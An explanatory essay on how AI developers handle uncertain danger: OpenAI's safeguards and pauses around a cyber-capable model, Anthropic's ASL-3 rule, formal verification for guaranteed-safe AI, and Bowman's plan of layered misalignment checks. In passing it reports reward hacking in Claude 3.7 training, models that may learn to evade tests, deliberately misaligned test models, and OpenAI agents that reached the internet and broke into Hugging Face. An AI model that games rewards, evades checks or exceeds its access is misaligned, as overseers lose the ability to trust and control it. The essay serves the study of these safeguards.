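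The response took far more resources than a filter on a finished product. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, and it began to monitor every use in which the model could take actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models. A significant number of jobs were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety research to the new secure environments first.

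Whether this was cautious enough is debatable. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted only the work that did not meet its new controls. That is consistent with the rule if those controls were adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself.

OpenAI used the time to gather better evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of attacks on known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical.

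Confirmation came 25 days after the precaution began, and the precaution became prevention. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it might have spent those days developing a Critical model under weaker controls. The trigger worked well here, but one correct warning isn't enough to estimate how often such warnings would be false.

The extra safeguards also make the model less useful. OpenAI expected them to slow or stop some legitimate work at first, including work by people defending computer systems. The protection is also incomplete. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. This is a more proportionate answer to Sunstein's problem than a full release or a ban, provided that the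 defenders who need the model most can get it.

### Anthropic's burden of proof

Anthropic's rule in May 2025 was closer to the strong form of the principle. It required stronger protections, called ASL-3, for any model that had reached a dangerous level of ability or that Anthropic had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" that level. The protections therefore applied when Anthropic was uncertain about a model near that level. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had met the "sufficiently far below" standard earlier that year, but Claude Opus 4 did not.

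The company had decided to strengthen the protections before it had the results for Claude Opus 4. After the launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7, it expected that a model would soon need them, and it wanted time to find their faults first. The simple calculation leaves out this further benefit of acting early. A safeguard that a company first switches on once the danger is certain will probably have undiscovered faults.

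Sunstein's objection applies only weakly to this rule, because the burden of proof covered a narrow danger and the response was limited. Anthropic did not have to prove that Claude Opus 4 was safe in general, and it could release the model with the protections on. The company expected its new filter to block some harmless requests and raise its computing costs moderately. It also did not have to add the protections to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it tested at about the same time and that did not come close to the threshold.

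Anthropic planned to learn from the protections while they were running. It checked conversations afterwards to estimate how often the filter missed something or raised a false alarm, but this data could only help improve the filter. Anthropic also kept testing the model, and could end the precaution if the results showed that the model was below the threshold.

### When to stop

A precaution can reasonably end because the danger turns out to be small, or because the safeguards have become good enough to continue. Anthropic's condition for lifting ASL-3 was that the danger turn out to be small. OpenAI ended the hold on its largest training run because its safeguards had improved. It restarted the run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place, and confirmed four days later that Astra was as dangerous as it had feared.

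OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The policy is partly reasonable, because a safeguard prevents less harm when attackers can easily use another model. But it also means that one company's weak safeguards can give another company a reason to weaken its own.

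OpenAI's precaution in biology has lasted much longer than the one for Astra. In August 2025 OpenAI extended it from ChatGPT agent to the main reasoning model in GPT-5, again without definitive evidence, and in February 2026 it was still treating GPT-5.3-Codex the same way. This may well be right, since newer models are generally more capable and a safeguard is easier to keep than to build. But each refusal of a harmless request hinders a biologist's work, and a precaution that passes automatically from one model to the next can stay in place after the evidence no longer supports it. OpenAI could address this by setting a date for each review and publishing its reasons whenever it keeps the precaution.

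## When a guarantee is needed, and what it would take

Like safeguards, most precautions leave part of the danger in place. To eliminate a risk, engineers have to remove the hazard or prove that the failure cannot happen. They routinely remove hazards, and for some software they have proved that certain failures cannot happen. A group of AI researchers wants to extend such proofs to AI systems that act in the physical world.

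### Removing the hazard

ISO/IEC rank the ways to reduce a risk. Designers should first make the product inherently safe by changing its design or the way it operates. If that can't reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough, they should add guards and protective devices. Information for users comes last, and it must not replace better design or guards. Inherently safe design comes first because a protection built into the product will probably keep working, while experience shows that even well-designed guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

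Suppose a company wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions about their orders, but worries that it might delete the records. The company could tell its staff never to ask for deletions, or have a filter block deletion commands, but a strangely worded request might get past the filter. A better design would give the agent a copy of the records and no connection to the originals, so that no request could make it delete them.

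This works because the agent doesn't need to change the records to do its job. But often the hazard is the ability that customers want. A model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and a developer who removed that ability would have nothing to sell to defenders. The developer could still remove the hazard by not building the model, but that would also remove all the benefits.

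### How narrow a foolproof feature is

Some electrical plugs fit their sockets only one way, so the live wire in the appliance always connects to the live contact in the wall. This design is as foolproof as engineering gets against putting the plug in backwards, because it works even if people don't read the instructions or pay attention.

A plug that fits only one way doesn't protect against a frayed cable or a hairdryer in the bath. It prevents a reversed connection only if an electrician wired the socket correctly. If the wires behind the wall are swapped, the connection is reversed even when the plug goes in as intended. The shape stops people from inserting the plug backwards through carelessness, but someone determined to do so could file it to fit.

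Similarly, the agent with a copy of the records can't delete the originals, but it can still misread an order or give one customer another's address. That guarantee also depends on the agent having no connection to the originals. OpenAI thought it had this kind of protection in July 2026. It believed its agents couldn't attack anyone over the internet because they had no route to it, but they did have one.

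### Guaranteed safe AI

A plug can be foolproof because it has one job and its designer can list the ways to insert it. Nobody can list everything a capable AI system might do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to deal with this by proof. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
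- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proof can limit the probability of a harm without ruling it out completely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as an area of research, and includes systems with a guaranteed probability of meeting their specification. For example, a verifier might show that a power grid's controller will cause a blackout less than once in a thousand years.

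The three parts can serve as a gatekeeper. The AI system proposes an action, and the gatekeeper allows it only with a proof that the action meets the specification. Nobody then has to understand the AI system itself, which is a large advantage when the system consists of billions of numbers produced by training.

### A valid proof and an overflowing tank

Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a 1,000-litre water tank. The specification is that the level must never exceed 1,000 litres. According to the world model, an open valve adds at most 50 litres a minute, a closed valve adds nothing, and the sensor reads the level exactly. Once a minute the AI may request to open the valve, and a simple gatekeeper allows this only if the sensor shows 950 litres or less.

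The proof is short. Let L be the level at the start of a minute.

- If L ≤ 950, the level a minute later is at most 950 + 50 = 1,000.
- If L > 950, the valve stays shut and the level cannot rise.

A tank that starts at or below 1,000 litres therefore never overflows, however clever or malicious the AI is, as long as the AI can only make requests.

Now suppose the sensor reads 3 per cent low. When it shows 950 litres, the tank holds about 979, and another minute of water brings the level to 1,029. Every step of the proof is correct, but the tank overflows because the world model was wrong about the sensor.

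The specification can also be wrong. Suppose the tank supplies a hospital. If the AI never asks to open the valve, the tank won't overflow, so the system meets its specification, but the hospital runs out of water.

Engineers can repair both faults, but each repair has a drawback. If the gatekeeper opens the valve only at 900 litres or less, the proof holds for any sensor that reads up to 5 per cent low, but the tank stores less water. A rule that the level must never fall below 200 litres would protect the hospital, but nobody can prove that the tank will meet it without assuming that the mains supply never fails. The repaired proof still assumes that the AI can't tamper with the gatekeeper's software, which is much harder to believe of an AI system that is better at hacking than the gatekeeper's authors than of a program that runs a valve.

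### How much of the world a proof can cover

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather that person spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Moving the problem does seem useful in the tank example, where three assumptions about a valve are much easier to check than a neural network. This advantage disappears when the world model has to cover a whole economy or a human body.

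Good predictions are not enough to make a world model safe to rely on, either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works, mostly on models that AI systems use to predict the results of their actions. Errors can enter through observations, memory, predictions, plans, actions or later updates, and any of them can lead to an unsafe decision. The tank's sensor, for example, was wrong by only 3 per cent, but at the one level where accuracy mattered.

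Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed case against the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used formal verification, which proves properties of a system by logical deduction, on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered bugs in the code, but not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

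The dangers that worry people most are harder to model than a landing. One of Dickson's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. To prove a new virus harmless, someone would have to predict what it does inside a person over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of one cell's life. The researchers had chosen that cell for its simplicity, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells.

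A commenter on the essay calls this objection unfair, because Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That needs no simulation, since a program could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could prove that it never approves a match. This foolproof feature would be useful but about as narrow as the plug, because a new pathogen wouldn't be on the list. Dickson's objection still applies to a broader aim he quotes from the same proposal, which is to keep the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence below a set limit.

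Even a perfect proof applies only to a machine that matches the design it describes. A buyer can check the proof's logic but can't easily check that a machine's wiring matches that design. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the proof they received describes the model that is answering them. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

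Some researchers think there are also limits no engineering could overcome. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that if cases can be arbitrarily complex, no finite verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that any verifier fast enough to be practical is too weak to certify the full specification of a general system that can modify itself.

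Neither argument rules out a verifier that approves some safe actions and refuses any it can't prove safe. The tank's gatekeeper does this. At 960 litres it keeps the valve shut, even if the water pressure is so low that only 10 litres would come in. This hardly matters for a tank, but a general assistant that refused every action it couldn't prove safe might refuse nearly all of them.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

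The most encouraging results come from software, where a proof about code requires modelling much less of the world. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes using powerful neural networks to write programs with proofs, then running the programs instead of the networks. AI systems wrote such programs for 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but for only 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The success rate for automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

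An 82 per cent success rate would be terrible for a safeguard, but here a failed attempt mainly wastes time, because the checker rejects any program without a valid proof. The larger danger is that someone writes the wrong specification and the program provably does the wrong thing. These percentages don't measure that risk.

Tegmark's approach works only for skills that someone can write down as a program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket, but not the way she recognises her mother. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they have learned into code. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but expects neural networks to keep outperforming it at the tasks they do best, so developers will still run networks and have to deal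 with their risks.

The largest public test of the whole scheme has been Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple led at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original aim in 2024 was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. In 2025 ARIA cancelled a phase that would have trained specialised AI for this and moved the phase's £18 million to software tools.

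Dalrymple's explanation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) was that ordinary models were improving so fast that they would soon be able to do much of this work anyway. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This promises much less than a gatekeeper for powerful AI, but it is much more believable because an American defence programme showed about a decade ago that verification can make software meaningfully more secure.

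By May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, thought a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and on making society more resilient. Ammann also largely agrees with the critics about where the difficulty lies. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people must be able to examine those carefully. The programme also aims to compare a system's observations with its world model while it runs. In the tank, this could mean comparing the level sensor with a meter on the inlet pipe, which would reveal the 3 per cent error before the water reached the top.

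Dalrymple has turned to a different approach to alignment, based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he calls his former self "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys". His change of mind doesn't refute the research programme he helped found, and work on verified software has done well without him. But nobody has yet built a gatekeeper for a general AI system, and the people best placed to try are now working on less ambitious projects.

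### Whether anything less than proof will do

If proofs about powerful AI are so hard to get, it matters whether people need them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished two claims. The normative claim is that it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without a proof-level guarantee that it will be beneficial, given how bad extinction would be. The empirical claim is that without something like a proof, catastrophe is nearly inevitable. Someone who thought an unproven system had a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe could accept the normative claim and reject the empirical one. Shah was unsure about the normative claim, because powerful AI might reduce other dangers, and he disagreed with the empirical claim.

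Tegmark says in *Provably Safe AI* that AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, should be illegal without provable safety limits, or at least quantitative ones. He compares this to the rules for medicines. The comparison supports only the demand for quantitative limits, because drug companies get their numbers from trials on patients, not from mathematical proofs.

Some risks are too small to measure with trials, though. Testers would need about three million realistic trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million per use, and the first failure might be the catastrophe. A guarantee is therefore needed when people will tolerate only a risk too small for tests to confirm and nobody could repair the damage afterwards. That guarantee might be a calculated failure rate, like those used for aircraft, rather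 than a proof.

Shah also sketched the best short argument he could find for the empirical claim: powerful AI will change the world too much for the result to be neutral, there are far more ways for it to go badly than well, and only a proof could rule out all the bad ones. He thought this might be right if the only way to build AI were to write down a goal and hand it to a machine that pursued it perfectly, but there are many other ways.

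Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer "No" on the book's website to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" They think a proof about how a superintelligence will behave is probably impossible even in principle, because its assumptions about the real world could be wrong. Their example is a computer attack called rowhammer. A proof that assumes ideal transistors might show that no program can change a certain memory cell without writing to it. But in a real computer, an attacker can change that cell by rapidly changing the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically.

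Yudkowsky and Soares also approve of taking justified risks. They argue that current knowledge falls so far short of what the task requires that a superintelligence built with it would predictably kill everyone, which is a different objection from saying that a small chance of disaster remains until a proof removes it. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where it doesn't matter that the seat belts are faulty. A critic therefore can't refute them by showing that proof is too high a standard, because the disagreement is about how likely disaster is.

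### Systems that allow no second attempt

Engineers normally learn from failures, which works as long as they survive them. Suppose a new design has a 30 per cent chance of failing, and engineers learn enough from each failure to halve that chance. After five failures, the chance is below 1 per cent. But if the first failure would kill everyone, there is a 30 per cent chance that everyone dies before anyone can improve the design.

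Steven Byrnes worked at an engineering firm before he turned to AI safety. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he describes a component that some of his colleagues built for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it for heat and radiation, but it had to work the first time it reached the sun. Byrnes thinks the same will be true the first time that AI systems more capable than people spread around the world and have a chance to take power permanently.

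The component worked, and Byrnes describes how such teams manage this without a proof. They know exactly what the device has to do and the conditions it will face. They understand it well enough to calculate its performance from its parts, and they compare those calculations with large amounts of test data. If a device passes a test but runs slightly hotter than predicted, that is a warning that the engineers have misunderstood something.

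Byrnes wrote partly in response to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who in 2021 called it a terrible mistake for people worried about extinction to reject the safety practices of other fields. In 2022, Achiam called for hundreds of pages of specifications for how AI should behave. Byrnes thinks AGI requires such safety practices at a minimum, but that nobody knows how to apply them to it. A company that wants an AI system to start and run a business, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon, can't specify what the system should do each day, because it wants the system to think of things nobody else has.

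One reply is to specify only what the system must *not* do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a clever system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and that a system that reliably followed the spirit of the rules wouldn't need a long list. This is a persuasive argument against relying on a complete list. But one commenter mentions industrial safety methods that start with a few unacceptable outcomes and work back to the conditions that allow them. These methods could still rule out some disasters.

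Byrnes thinks that even if AI improves gradually and developers can test each version before the next, the conditions of the test will still differ too much from the conditions of use. A car might be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless at high speed in cold rain. Engineers can predict how it will do in the rain without trying it only if they understand why it works on the track. By the same argument, developers need to understand why their AI works, and a formal proof would be only one way to express that understanding.

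### Bowman's bumpers

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that this understanding will arrive in time. In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), he compares his alternative to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The developer trains a model with current methods, then examines it in several ways at once, for example by studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the likely cause and tries again from an earlier stage of training. When no warning signs remain, the developer releases the model gradually and keeps monitoring it.

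Anthropic did this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found signs of reward hacking on programming tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

Bowman admits that no single check is reliable enough, and that his plan largely gives up on confident arguments from principle that a model is safe. He expects about half a dozen good checks to be enough, because a model would have to evade them all at once, but this depends on the checks not sharing weaknesses. He also wants researchers who know all the checks to try to build misaligned models that can get past them. If the researchers fail, that is only indirect evidence that the checks work, because there are many more possible misaligned models than they could try.

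How well the plan works depends heavily on how often training goes wrong. Let m be the share of training attempts that produce a dangerously misaligned model, and s the share of those models that get past every check. If well-aligned models always pass and the attempts are independent, the chance that the model which finally passes is misaligned is

ms / (ms + 1 − m).

| Attempts that go wrong | Final model misaligned, if checks miss 5% | Final model misaligned, if checks miss 1% |
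|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 1% |
| 95% | 49% | 16% |
| 99% | 83% | 50% |

Checks that work well when half the attempts succeed are close to useless when only one in a hundred does. The number of attempts needed to pass gives developers some warning of this. If the checks miss 5 per cent of faulty models, a model passes after about two attempts on average when half the attempts go wrong, and after about 17 when 99 per cent do. Developers should therefore worry more about a model that passes only after many failures than about one that passes on the first attempt.

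Bowman gives another reason for that worry. Every round of testing and retraining favours models that can evade the tests, so the miss rate itself may rise. He thinks a developer with a full set of excellent checks could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much loss, but that a handful of rounds could be too many for a developer with only two or three. However, a developer who learns from each failure should do better than the independent attempts in the table.

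The plan is meant for AI about as capable as human experts. Bowman expects its assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people, which might evade checks in ways no human tester would think of. He hopes that by then well-aligned AI systems will be doing much of the safety research. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also emphasizes detection, ranking it above prevention, but argues that an "AI scientist" will not solve the safety problem.

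### The facts in dispute

Yudkowsky and Soares would put m close to 100 per cent for a superintelligence, while Bowman thinks that current methods can probably align early AGI. They may both be right, since they are describing different systems. They disagree about whether success with early AGI would help enough with superintelligence. Bowman's evidence is that models in wide use had shown no deep conflict with their developers' intentions. He wrote that in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and his evidence came from systems much less capable than those that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

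The two sides also disagree about whether checks would catch a model that was trying to hide something. Bowman reports essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is limited evidence, because he could not report a case that nobody had caught. Models deliberately trained to be misaligned provide better evidence, since the testers know what there is to find. In one such trial at Anthropic, several independent methods revealed important facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests had missed, although the conditions were fairly favourable.

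It also matters whether small failures with the same cause will come before the fatal one, because people can learn from them. The Hugging Face incident shows that AI can fail seriously without ending the world. But OpenAI had earlier warnings and the break-in still happened, so a small failure helps only if someone acts on it. A deceptive system might also give no warning.

Even a large failure might not be final. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, though it omits caveats for readability. If the claim is right, the argument that we need a guarantee because we would get no second attempt is much weaker. Byrnes, however, thinks that AI systems faster, more numerous and more competent than people could wipe out humanity if they wanted to.

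The dispute is also about time. Bowman thinks a definitive solution to alignment could easily take many years, and that competition and weak regulation mean developers can't count on having that long. He supports imperfect checks partly because he thinks nothing better will be ready. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop, which would provide those years if governments could enforce it, whereas OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks.
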